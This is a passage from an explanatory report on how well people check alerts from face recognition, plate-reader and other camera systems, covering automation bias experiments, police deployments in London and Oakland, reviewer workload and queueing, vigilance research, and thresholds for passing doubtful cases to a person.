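| 93% | Verdict only, accuracy unknown | 74% | 81% |
| 55% | Verdict only, accuracy known | 74% | 74% |
| 55% | Verdict only, accuracy unknown | 76% | 75% |
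| 90% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 77% | 83% |

People were more accurate with good software than without it, but less accurate than the software alone. Anyone who copied every answer from the 98% accurate software would have made two mistakes in 84 pairs. Participants who saw its answers without scores made about 14 on average. They must have overruled at least 12 correct answers on average, even though the researchers had told them how accurate the software was.

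Wrong labels from the software also led participants to make more mistakes. Carragher and Hancock compared their answers with those of other participants who had judged the same pairs without help, so the effect can't be explained by those pairs being harder. In the first experiment, a wrong label lowered the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points for matches and 15 for mismatches. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs.

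Following a wrong label in this way is often a sign of automation bias, but the bias can be hard to distinguish from reasonable reliance on the software. Someone who knows the software is right 98% of the time and can't tell whether two blurry faces match is sensible to accept its answer, though they will occasionally be wrong. Bias is a better description when the person has good evidence against the answer and accepts it anyway.

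One of the experiments comes close to testing that. The researchers planted errors on the pairs that people found easiest, which 89% to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs fell when the wrong label was on screen, and the team scored 83% to the software's 90%, although the researchers had expected participants to spot the errors and finally beat the software. Most people presumably still got the easy pairs right, but some misjudged pairs they would have got right alone.

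More encouragingly, the 55% accurate software was barely better than a coin toss but did not make people less accurate, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. So people do notice, to some extent, that a system is bad, but they seem unable to tell which of a good system's answers are wrong.

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, the software is right 97.6% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 pairs of faces, the software will be right and the person wrong about 244 times (1,000 × 0.976 × 0.25), and the reverse will happen about 18 times (1,000 × 0.024 × 0.75). Someone who insisted on their own answer at every disagreement would therefore fix about 18 errors and introduce about 244. To improve on the software, they would have to overrule it only when they were more than 97.6% sure, and their confidence would have to be accurate. Carragher and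 Hancock point out that people have only moderate insight into their own ability with faces.

The result is very different for a reviewer who sees only alerts, most of them false. At the invented shop's middle threshold, the same 75% accurate person would rightly reject about 37 false alerts and wrongly reject four or five correct ones, so roughly nine in ten rejections would be right. This estimate is optimistic because false alerts tend to involve people who look alike. Still, a laboratory team's failure to beat 98% accurate software is no argument against using a reviewer in a shop where most alerts are wrong.

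### The pull of an answer already on the screen

Earlier experiments had shown that a label sways people even when they have reason to disregard it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) paired faces with labels from an invented system that was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People did best when the label was right and worse when it was wrong or undecided. According to Kokje and colleagues, this held even when the researchers told participants to ignore the labels. In another part of the study, participants first completed a round in which every label was right and they learned their scores. Afterwards they relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when one was wrong. A guard who has confirmed a month of correct alerts may likewise become more likely to accept a wrong one.

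An earlier decision can also sway reviewers who believe a person made it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some believed they were reviewing a computer's decisions, others a person's, and others saw no earlier decision. The earlier decisions shifted ratings by about as much whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a person. Yet when the researchers asked whom they trusted, volunteers put themselves first, the computer next and other people last. What people say about their trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will influence them.

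If an earlier verdict sways people no matter who or what gave it, a second reviewer under the EU's two-person rule who sees "confirmed by J. Smith" is likely to repeat some of Smith's mistakes.

A label influences people more when the picture gives them less information. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the software when the faces wore masks. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, both right and wrong labels influenced people's answers most on the hardest pairs. A hood or bad light may well have the same effect on a reviewer, and would also make the software less reliable.

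Some people handle the software's advice better than others. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 follow-up to Carragher and Hancock's work in which people with more trust in automation gained more from the software's help. Participants who equalled or beat the software had also been better at matching faces to begin with. Trust stops people from overruling the software when it is right, but also from questioning it when it is wrong. Reviewers probably need both trust in the software and enough skill to recognise when it is wrong, so it matters who is chosen.

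### When a second judgement adds something

In the experiments so far, people could see the software's answer when they made their judgement. Another approach, called fusion, is to collect the human and software judgements separately and combine them by formula. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested forensic face examiners, specialists who compare faces for a living, alongside recognition software. Carragher and Hancock summarise this work as showing that a weighted average of human and software judgements can be more accurate than either alone.

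An invented example shows why averaging the two ratings can work. Suppose that the examiner and the software each rate a pair from 0 (certainly different people) to 1 (certainly the same person), and that an average above 0.5 counts as a match. If the software gives 0.55 and the examiner gives 0.1, the average is 0.325, so the pair doesn't count as a match. If the software gives 0.95 and the examiner gives 0.4, the average is 0.675, so the pair does. In both cases the more confident rating decides the result, and the formula replaces the weighing that participants in the other experiments did badly.

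However, fusion is hard to apply to alerts, because the examiner has to judge the pair without knowing the software's answer, and receiving an alert already shows that the software found a match. An operator could avoid this by mixing in pairs that the software had rejected, but this would give the reviewer more work. Carragher and Hancock add that a fusion system would still need a way for a person to flag a glaring error, because the average might otherwise override that person's judgment.

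Fusion, like a second reviewer, helps only if the person and the software make different mistakes. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested this with two recognition models and 543 pairs of photographs, including all 363 that at least one model had got wrong. Three people judged each pair without seeing the software's answer, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

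At least one model had wrongly matched 126 pairs of different people, and the human panels caught all but six of these errors, or about 95%. They did much worse with two pictures of the same person, taking about 30% of those pairs for different people. The 30% figure exaggerates the problem, because most of these pairs were ones that a model had also missed. People were more likely to misjudge a pair when both models had missed it than when only one had.

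So people's errors overlap with the software's, but unevenly. Carragher and Hancock found much the same when they compared people's accuracy on each pair with the software's similarity score. For matches, the correlation was 0.56 (1 would be perfect), so people and software tended to do worse on the same pairs. For mismatches, it was only −0.27 (negative because a high score makes the software more likely to mistake a mismatch for a match). This helps people who review alerts, because a false alert is a mismatch, and people are most likely to catch the software's mistakes on mismatches.

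A catch rate of 95% is still too high to expect from one guard, because the panels had three members and no label to sway them. Some pairs were also easy for people because the two faces seemed to differ in gender or ethnicity. A search through a long watchlist tends to produce false matches between people who look very alike, and human checkers are worse at catching those. Without any label, participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiments recognized only 53% to 60% of the hardest mismatches as different people, depending on the set, but about 97% of the easiest.

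Each panel also had one white, one black and one Asian member, and averaging their results hides large differences between them. According to Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, white participants misjudged 45% of the pairs of black faces and 10% of the pairs of white faces. Black participants misjudged 55% of the pairs of white faces and 4% of the pairs of black faces. Asian participants did not do best with Asian faces, so the researchers call the results only partial evidence that people are better with faces of their own race. The software's error rate was between 7% and 9% for all three groups of faces. A single reviewer could therefore add a disparity that the software did not have.

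A larger study points more towards overlap. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame compared commercial and open-source face recognition with the judgements of 4,000 people. The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) reports that people and AI usually agree about how similar two faces are. People who are naturally good with faces agree with the software at least 15% more often, depending on the model. That may mean both are right more often, but it could also mean that an employer who hires the best face matchers gets reviewers whose mistakes overlap more with the software's. The study measured agreement about similarity, so it doesn't show how often people and software get the same pair wrong.

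Results from other fields are consistent with this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

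In face matching with good photographs, human review now makes results less accurate than the software alone, since the software is right 93% or 98% of the time and people are right about 75% of the time. Kokje's results two years later also suggest this, even though her participants were much closer to the software's level. An experienced naturalist checking pictures from a wildlife camera with a weak model could well improve accuracy. None of these face experiments tested people checking for weapons or animals, so they don't show that people do equally badly at those tasks.

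### Do trained staff do better?

Most participants in these experiments were students or people who take online surveys for a small payment. Professionals might take more care, but their practice does not seem to make them more accurate. White and colleagues (2014) tested passport officers, who on average did no better than untrained people, as Carragher and Hancock note. Individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct, a far larger gap than the average difference between officers and untrained people.

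Passport staff also struggled when they had software to help. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a commercial system to search millions of images and return the eight faces most like the one in question. Participants picked out the right person 45% of the time when that person was among the eight, and correctly rejected all eight 45% of the time when the person was absent. Students and passport officers who used face recognition software in their daily work both made errors on more than half of the trials. Picking from a list is harder than checking a single pair, so this result applies more to police searches of recorded images than to a live alert.

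Forensic examiners are an exception, as they outperformed untrained people in the work by Phillips and colleagues. But few shops employ one, and an officer who gets an alert on a phone has little time to compare faces as carefully as an examiner does.

Motivation may matter more than practice. Participants faced no consequences for wrong answers, and Kokje and colleagues cite two face-matching studies without AI in which people made fewer errors when errors had consequences. A guard who risks a complaint for accusing the wrong customer might therefore check more carefully than a student does. But a guard who also risks blame for letting a thief in might be more inclined to accept the alert.

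The laboratory conditions were also easy in other ways. When Kokje's pairs showed the same man, the two photographs had been taken minutes apart, while a watchlist picture may be years old. Participants worked in short blocks with breaks between them. People rely more on the software when they have to hurry, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

However, cropping a photograph removes much of what a real reviewer could use. An officer can see that the man in front of them is a head taller than the suspect, or ask for his name. Participants also judged strangers, whereas a shopkeeper may know the barred customer by sight. These advantages could be large, but the experiments weren't designed to measure them.

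### What happened on London's streets

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex's Human Rights, Big Data & Technology Project observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition and published the first independent review of them in July 2019. They noticed a "presumption to intervene". Officers tended to approach the people the system matched, including some who turned out not to be on the watchlist, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*.

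This looks like automation bias outside the laboratory, and Computer Weekly describes it that way. But observers can't easily distinguish bias from other reasons for approaching someone. An officer who doubts a match may decide that the quickest way to check it is to ask the person's name. For an innocent passer-by, that conversation is already a police stop, or feels like one, so a review that regularly ends in an approach offers little protection even if the officer has an open mind.

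Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes argued in 2021 that live facial recognition makes suspicion begin with the computer rather than with an officer's own judgement, as it does when officers recognise a suspect themselves. Officers then act more like intermediaries who interpret the computer's suggestion. They wrote that the technology has a "framing and priming role" in how suspicion arises. This fits Howard's finding that a prior verdict shifts how alike two faces seem to people, although the police study did not measure how many wrong matches officers accepted as a result.

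Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025 that, because matches can be wrong, an alert alone does not give police the "reasonable suspicion" they need to detain someone. A person whom officers stop only because of an alert is therefore free not to answer their questions. Being stopped would be less serious if people knew this and felt able to walk away, but many probably wouldn't.

The 2019 observations may not describe police practice now, because the software and the force's policy have both changed. But false alerts have become so rare that officers get almost no practice at rejecting them, and Fysh and Bindemann's experiment suggests that a run of correct answers makes people rely on a system more.

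The court papers in Thompson's case give a rough idea of how often officers catch an error. Four of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to no contact. If officers rejected all four, they caught a third of the errors before approaching anyone. The true figure may be lower, since officers could have lost sight of some of those people in the crowd, and 12 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

Police could easily collect better figures. In 2021 Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee that police should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers decide against the software's advice. If forces also recorded which of those decisions were right, they could distinguish reviewers who catch false alerts from those who just reject many alerts.

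## How do speed and scale limit what people can check?

People who check alerts from real cameras may wait months for one or get thousands a day, and either makes the job harder. Participants in face-matching experiments, by contrast, get a steady supply of pairs to judge. The number of alerts, and how many are false, depends partly on the software and partly on who passes the camera.

### Two London deployments

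The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to scan more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The British Transport Police, which covers the railways, tried the technology at some of London's busiest stations from February to July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives the results, which journalists at Liberty Investigates obtained.

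| | Metropolitan Police | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3,000,000 | over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | about 1 in 300,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 0% |

Both forces use software from the Japanese company NEC, and it wrongly matched passers-by at similarly low rates in both places. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, 500,000 faces would produce one or two false alerts. But that rate is unreliable because it is based on one false alert. In June 2026, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) put the count at 330,000 faces, so the same alert gave a rate of 1 in 330,000.

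The difference in precision comes from the number of correct alerts. The Metropolitan Police had one correct alert for about every 1,450 faces. At that rate, the railway trial would have produced around 340 correct alerts, and its one false alert would hardly have affected precision. The Metropolitan Police's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, is a closer comparison. It scanned 470,000 people and also had one false alert, but officers made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

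The most likely explanation is a low base rate, since few or none of the people on the railway watchlist seem to have walked past the cameras. The British Transport Police said they had started with a more limited watchlist, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), a Russian account of the Guardian's reporting. The Metropolitan Police's list, by comparison, holds almost 17,000 people. Location probably matters too, because more than 60% of those arrested in the Croydon trial had committed their offences in Croydon, whereas many people in a big station come from elsewhere.

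Wanted people may also have passed the cameras and been missed by the software. CNews notes that during the trial, railway officers arrested people wanted by the courts and other forces without help from the cameras. Those people may not have been on the watchlist or gone near a camera, so the arrests don't prove that the system missed anyone. But no one can tell from the number of alerts alone whether no wanted people passed or the software missed them.

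Police and campaigners have long disagreed about which error rate to publish. Big Brother Watch objected when the Metropolitan Police gave an earlier rate of 1 false match in 6,000 faces, because 14 of the 22 matches observed in that period had been wrong. Both figures are useful, because the rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of a false match, while officers can use the rate per alert to judge how much to doubt an alert.

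Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that the false alert rate per face should be 0.1% or less in most settings. At 0.1%, three million faces would produce about 3,000 false alerts. With 2,067 correct alerts, precision would be only 41%, so officers would have to reject most alerts.

London's police officers have few alerts to check. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts in six hours at Ilford on 6 January, from about 18,000 faces, and 11 in five hours at Harrow the same day. All 23 were correct, but nine led to no action, so confirming the match was only part of the officers' job.

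Such rare errors are also hard to learn from. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. The force says the imbalance is not statistically significant, but so few cases are also weak evidence that the system treats everyone alike.

### A million alerts in Oakland

Police in Oakland, California, have the opposite problem. Their 290 Flock Safety cameras read number plates and compare them with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles. The department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), records 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 alerts in 2025. That averages about two alerts a minute, although only one read in 580 triggered an alert.

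Officers never received most of the alerts. Stolen plates and stolen vehicles accounted for 653,566 of them, or 59%, and the department keeps notifications for both switched off. It says it can't respond to these alerts on top of its emergency calls. Flock has been working on a way to turn the notifications on only in quieter hours, but the feature didn't exist when the department wrote its report.

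Other police agencies' lists produced a further 330,905 alerts. If Oakland left those to the agencies concerned, its own officers had about 115,000 to deal with, or 13 an hour. Most of these came from the department's custom lists, which officers sometimes use only to follow a vehicle's movements for an investigation. Judging by the totals, 3,779 alerts, about ten a day, were for vehicles linked to felonies. Officers respond to these by broadcasting the details and searching the area, sometimes with a helicopter.

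The total is also higher than the number of vehicles involved, since a stolen car can set off an alert at every camera it passes. Carscoops (2026) quotes the critic Bryan Culbertson as saying that Flock sent 70 alerts for each car stolen. That ratio seems to fit the second half of 2024 rather than 2025, since there were about 210,000 alerts for stolen plates and vehicles in those six months. Software that grouped repeated sightings of one car would greatly reduce the checking without hiding any car from the police.

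The department logged 425 successful outcomes for 2025, including 162 arrests. Dividing this total by the number of alerts would not give the alerts' precision, because some successes came from searches of stored data and an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest. The report gives no count of misread plates or outdated list entries. Its audit sampled 496 of the officers' own searches to see whether they had recorded a reason and a case number, but did not measure the accuracy of alerts.

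### How many alerts can one person check?

A camera's owner can estimate the work before buying anything. The load on reviewers is

alerts per hour × minutes per alert ÷ (60 × number of reviewers).

If checking a plate alert took two minutes, checking all of Oakland's alerts would take about 36,700 hours a year, the work of about 22 people at 1,700 hours each. A city might pay for that. But if officers spent half an hour responding to each alert, they would need about 550,000 hours a year, or more than 320 full-time officers. Hiring reviewers would not have solved Oakland's problem unless the reviewers could discard most alerts before anyone sent out a car.

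The same calculation works for the invented shop with 10,000 visitors. If they come over a ten-hour day and each alert takes two minutes to check, the middle threshold gives about seven alerts an hour, which take 14 minutes to check. The low threshold gives 42 alerts an hour, which take 84 minutes, more than one guard can handle. The owner's choice of threshold therefore also determines how many staff the shop needs. Requiring two people to confirm each match roughly doubles the work.

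A load below 100% doesn't guarantee a prompt check, because alerts come in bunches. A reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to check alerts that haven't arrived yet, so it takes spare time later to clear a sudden rush. The closer the reviewer is to full use, the less spare time there is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check starts is

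minutes per alert × load ÷ (1 − load).

With checks that take two minutes on average, one reviewer can handle at most 30 alerts an hour. The waits look like this:

| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Going from 24 alerts an hour to 27 adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. Above 30 an hour, the backlog grows until the rate drops. Real queues vary. If every check took exactly two minutes, for example, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply near full load.

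When two reviewers share one queue of 54 alerts an hour, each is as busy as a single reviewer handling 27, but the average wait falls from 18 minutes to about eight and a half. A monitoring company that serves many shops has this advantage, though its staff lack the shopkeeper's local knowledge.

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by rushing. At 28.5 alerts an hour, cutting each check from two minutes to one reduces the average wait from 38 minutes to less than one minute. A manager who measures only response times would miss that the reviewer is probably accepting more of the software's mistakes, because people rely on it more when they have to hurry.

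### Watching for a long time

When alerts are rare, people find it hard to stay attentive. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem because radar operators on wartime patrols seemed to be missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key.

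They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 28% in the last. Most of the decline came early, so a shift would have to be quite short to avoid it. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance.

Later researchers have argued about whether watchers become less able to see the signal over time or just more reluctant to report it. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani compared 99 young adults' answers at the start and end of a long task. They found both changes, along with more frequent lapses in which people seemed not to be attending at all. Encouraging a guard to report anything doubtful may help with the reluctance, but it won't prevent lapses.

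These results apply most directly to someone who watches live video, such as the operator in a London deployment who checks that the system is working. Alerts spare people much of that watching, but people who rely on them get no prompt when the system misses something or a camera stops working. Mackworth's task was duller than most security work, so the decline may not be the same size for a guard who walks around and talks to customers.

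### Looking for something rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport screeners search bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

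This seems to happen because people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Wolfe and Van Wert separated these two habits in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search* (2010). Both are reasonable in everyday life, where something unlikely usually isn't there, but they make people more likely to miss a rare and dangerous object such as a gun.

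Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses of rare targets were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let participants correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth having, but it can't help a reviewer who never noticed the object.

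The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. It is hard to attribute the effect to a lack of skill or motivation, because these were experts doing work they knew mattered.

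In camera-based systems, what is rare depends on the stage at which a person reviews the images. Weapons are rare in raw footage. If a model first removes most of the empty images, weapons become less rare among those that remain, which should help a reviewer find more of them. A person checking the Metropolitan Police's alerts is looking for false alerts, which make up about one in 200. Better software makes false alerts rarer, and so may make each one harder to catch.

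That last step is uncertain. Comparing two faces involves much less searching than looking for a gun in a cluttered picture, and studies of face matching disagree about whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. An owner can't assume that the radiologists' figures apply to guards, or that guards are unaffected.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a wider version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about chemical plants and other industrial processes. Designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator therefore handles the hardest cases without the routine work that would have kept their skills up.

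Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the system considers more information than a person can, or decides faster, the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

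Metropolitan Police officers get little practice at rejecting false alerts because these are so rare. An audit by Britain's data protection regulator found that the force doesn't refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's data protection arrangements as reasonable overall.

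The argument is weaker when the software makes more mistakes, because the people checking it get more practice. At the invented shop's middle threshold, for example, a guard rejects dozens of false alerts a day. For people whose systems are nearly always right, Bainbridge recommended doing the task by hand for part of each shift or practising on a simulator.

### Too fast for a person

Some actions have to happen before a person could approve them. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, when a child steps out 20 metres ahead. A driver who takes a second and a half to react will reach the child before touching the brake. If an automatic system starts braking after 0.2 seconds, the car will have travelled less than three metres. It needs about another 12 metres to stop on a dry road, so it stops before reaching the child.

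An automatic braking system can't wait for a person to confirm that the camera has seen a child. People can still decide beforehand how high the system's confidence must be before it brakes, and test it on pictures of children, shadows and plastic bags. Afterwards they can study the cases where it braked needlessly, since hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

It makes sense for a system to act without human approval when waiting would do more harm than an occasional wrong action. Emergency braking clearly meets this condition. So does a garden sprinkler aimed at herons, because spraying a cat by mistake does little harm. Speed alone isn't enough reason to leave people out. A barrier can refuse a car in a fraction of a second, but little harm comes from making the driver wait a minute while an attendant looks.

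### Seconds to decide

A street alert allows somewhat more time. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers about 28 metres in 20 seconds, and may then be round a corner. Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer to compare the camera image with the person, but probably not to check whether a court has since cancelled a warrant.

Operators can sometimes gain time to check by taking a milder action first. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission papers include a police policy under which officers may only follow a vehicle on the basis of an alert alone. Before stopping it, they must confirm that the plate, make, model and colour all match. They must also check the alert through the state's police computer network, because the hot lists may be out of date. Wrong plate-reader alerts in Los Angeles and Roseville show why these checks matter. Following a car for three minutes gives officers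 time to make them, with little burden on the driver.

A shop can do something similar by having a guard stay near a flagged customer while a colleague compares the pictures. Customers notice when staff follow them, so this does some harm, but it is easier to put right than a public accusation.

### Hours to decide

Much camera work isn't urgent. A car park can take a day to check a plate before posting a penalty notice, and a wildlife group can sort a month's pictures over a weekend. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect often have hours. A reviewer with time can ask for a better photograph, consult someone who knows the person or animal, or leave a doubtful case until the morning. A long queue delays the result but doesn't force anyone to guess.

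Deleting data can set a later deadline for review. The British Transport Police delete images from alerts within 24 hours and ordinary video from the cameras after 31 days. This protects the people in the pictures, but someone who complains after two months may find nothing left to review.

### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis combine these time limits. The car brakes and steers by itself, because a person in a distant office would react too late. When it meets something it can't interpret, such as a confusing set of traffic cones, it can slow down or stop and request help from a person. *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works at Waymo, the largest American operator. The car sends a request with its camera views, and a remote worker answers or suggests a route. The car's own software stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Passing a case to a person instead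 of deciding it by machine is called deferral. It works here because a car can usually wait somewhere safe for a few seconds.

How many helpers a fleet needs depends on how often its cars require help. In 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, said its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 100 cars would keep three helpers busy without a break. Because waits grow long when helpers are almost always busy, the company would need at least four or five to answer promptly.

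That calculation assumes cars request help at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. A fleet that needs only a few helpers on a normal day can overwhelm them when many cars meet the same problem at once. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively on their own.

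## Which images should the machine pass to a person?

Reviewers have limited time, so somebody has to choose which images they see. Oakland's police choose by type of alert, and Waymo's cars request help when they encounter something the software can't interpret. A more general method is to let the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. How well this works depends on how accurate the confidence scores are, how skilled the reviewer is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

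### The reject option

The simplest form of deferral, which researchers call the reject option, lets a model answer "don't know". Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out when a model should give that answer, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow.

Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, because somebody has to look at the image. If a model gives a 70% chance that a picture shows a knife, the answer "knife" will be wrong 30% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.3. If c is 0.2, rejecting the image has the lower penalty. In general, a model should reject an image when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds c.

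For a yes-or-no question, the model should answer "yes" when the probability is above 1 − c, "no" when it is below c, and reject everything in between. With c at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the software doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes". If c is above 0.5, the model should never reject, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

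Chow also showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold. The operator doesn't need to know the right answers, because 100 images that the model classifies with 90% confidence should contain about ten errors. This works only if the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to reject an image, ambiguity and novelty. An image of a half-hidden object that could be a knife or a phone is ambiguous. An image taken through a snow-covered lens is novel if the training data included nothing like it. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but a model can assign very high confidence to its answer on an image unlike any in its training data. Catching novel images therefore takes a separate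 test, such as measuring how much an image differs from the training data.

### Two thresholds

Chow's limits of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from the two ends of the scale because both kinds of error are equally serious. For camera operators, one kind is usually more serious than the other, so they may need to set the two limits separately. The system ignores images that score below the lower limit, acts on those above the upper one and sends the rest to a reviewer.

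*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) examines how to set the two thresholds when an operator can review only a fixed number of images. It assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that the reviewer is always right. If an alert has probability p of being correct, acting on it produces 1 − p errors on average and ignoring it produces p. Without a review, the system would choose the option with fewer expected errors, so a review prevents the smaller of p and 1 − p errors on average. This is 0.1 for an alert scored 0.9 and 0.5 for one scored 0.5. An operator who wants the most correct decisions should therefore review the images with scores closest to 0.5.

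The best range of scores to review changes with the operator's goal. Many engineers aim for a high F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The best single cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the system can achieve. If that maximum is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the images most worth reviewing have scores near 0.4. Muric and Minton's stated objective counts only correct positives, so a shop could maximise it by acting on every alert. Their main results use F1, which avoids this problem because false alerts reduce it.

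They simulated batches of 10,000 cases with 900 pairs of thresholds. In the main simulation, half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93. The formulas for those scores imply an F1 of about 0.88 with no review. They also imply that reviewing the most doubtful fifth of cases removes one error for roughly every four reviews, while reviewing the rest removes one for every eleven. Precision improved sharply with a little review and soon levelled off, whereas recall rose more gradually.

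The amount of review needed also depends on how the scores are spread. In Muric and Minton's simulations, a system with mostly low scores needed much more review than one with mostly high scores. Their company's real system, which matches records that refer to the same thing, also gives mostly low scores, but it reached an estimated F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing under 3% of cases. It needed so little review because nearly all its scores were extremely close to 0 or 1. Muric and Minton had no right answers to check against, so they calculated the F1 from the scores. If some of the scores near 0 or 1 were wrong, the estimate is too high.

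### What a fallible reviewer changes

To decide where to stop reviewing, a shop owner has to put a price on each outcome, because diminishing returns alone don't set a cutoff. Suppose that acting on a wrong alert costs 200, missing a real case costs 20 and a review costs 1. If p is the probability that the alert is right, acting on it costs 200 × (1 − p) on average and ignoring it costs 20 × p.

If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a review costs only 1. That is less than the expected cost of ignoring the alert, 20p, when p is above 0.05, and less than the expected cost of acting on it, 200 × (1 − p), when p is below 0.995. The owner should therefore send the reviewer any alert with p between 0.05 and 0.995.

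Now suppose that the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct alerts and wrongly approves 10% of false ones. The average cost of a review becomes

1 + 0.1 × 20p + 0.1 × 200(1 − p) = 21 − 18p.

This is less than the cost of ignoring the alert when 21 − 18p < 20p, which means p is above 21/38, or about 0.55. It is less than the cost of acting when 21 − 18p < 200 − 200p, which means p is below 179/182, or about 0.98.

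Most of the change is at the lower end. Ignoring an alert with a 30% chance of being right has an expected loss of 6, while sending it to this reviewer has an expected loss of 15.6. Almost all of the 15.6 comes from the reviewer wrongly approving action against innocent people the system could have left alone. At the upper end, the reviewer causes more loss by rejecting correct alerts than they prevent by catching the few false ones.

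The same calculation for other error rates gives these ranges:

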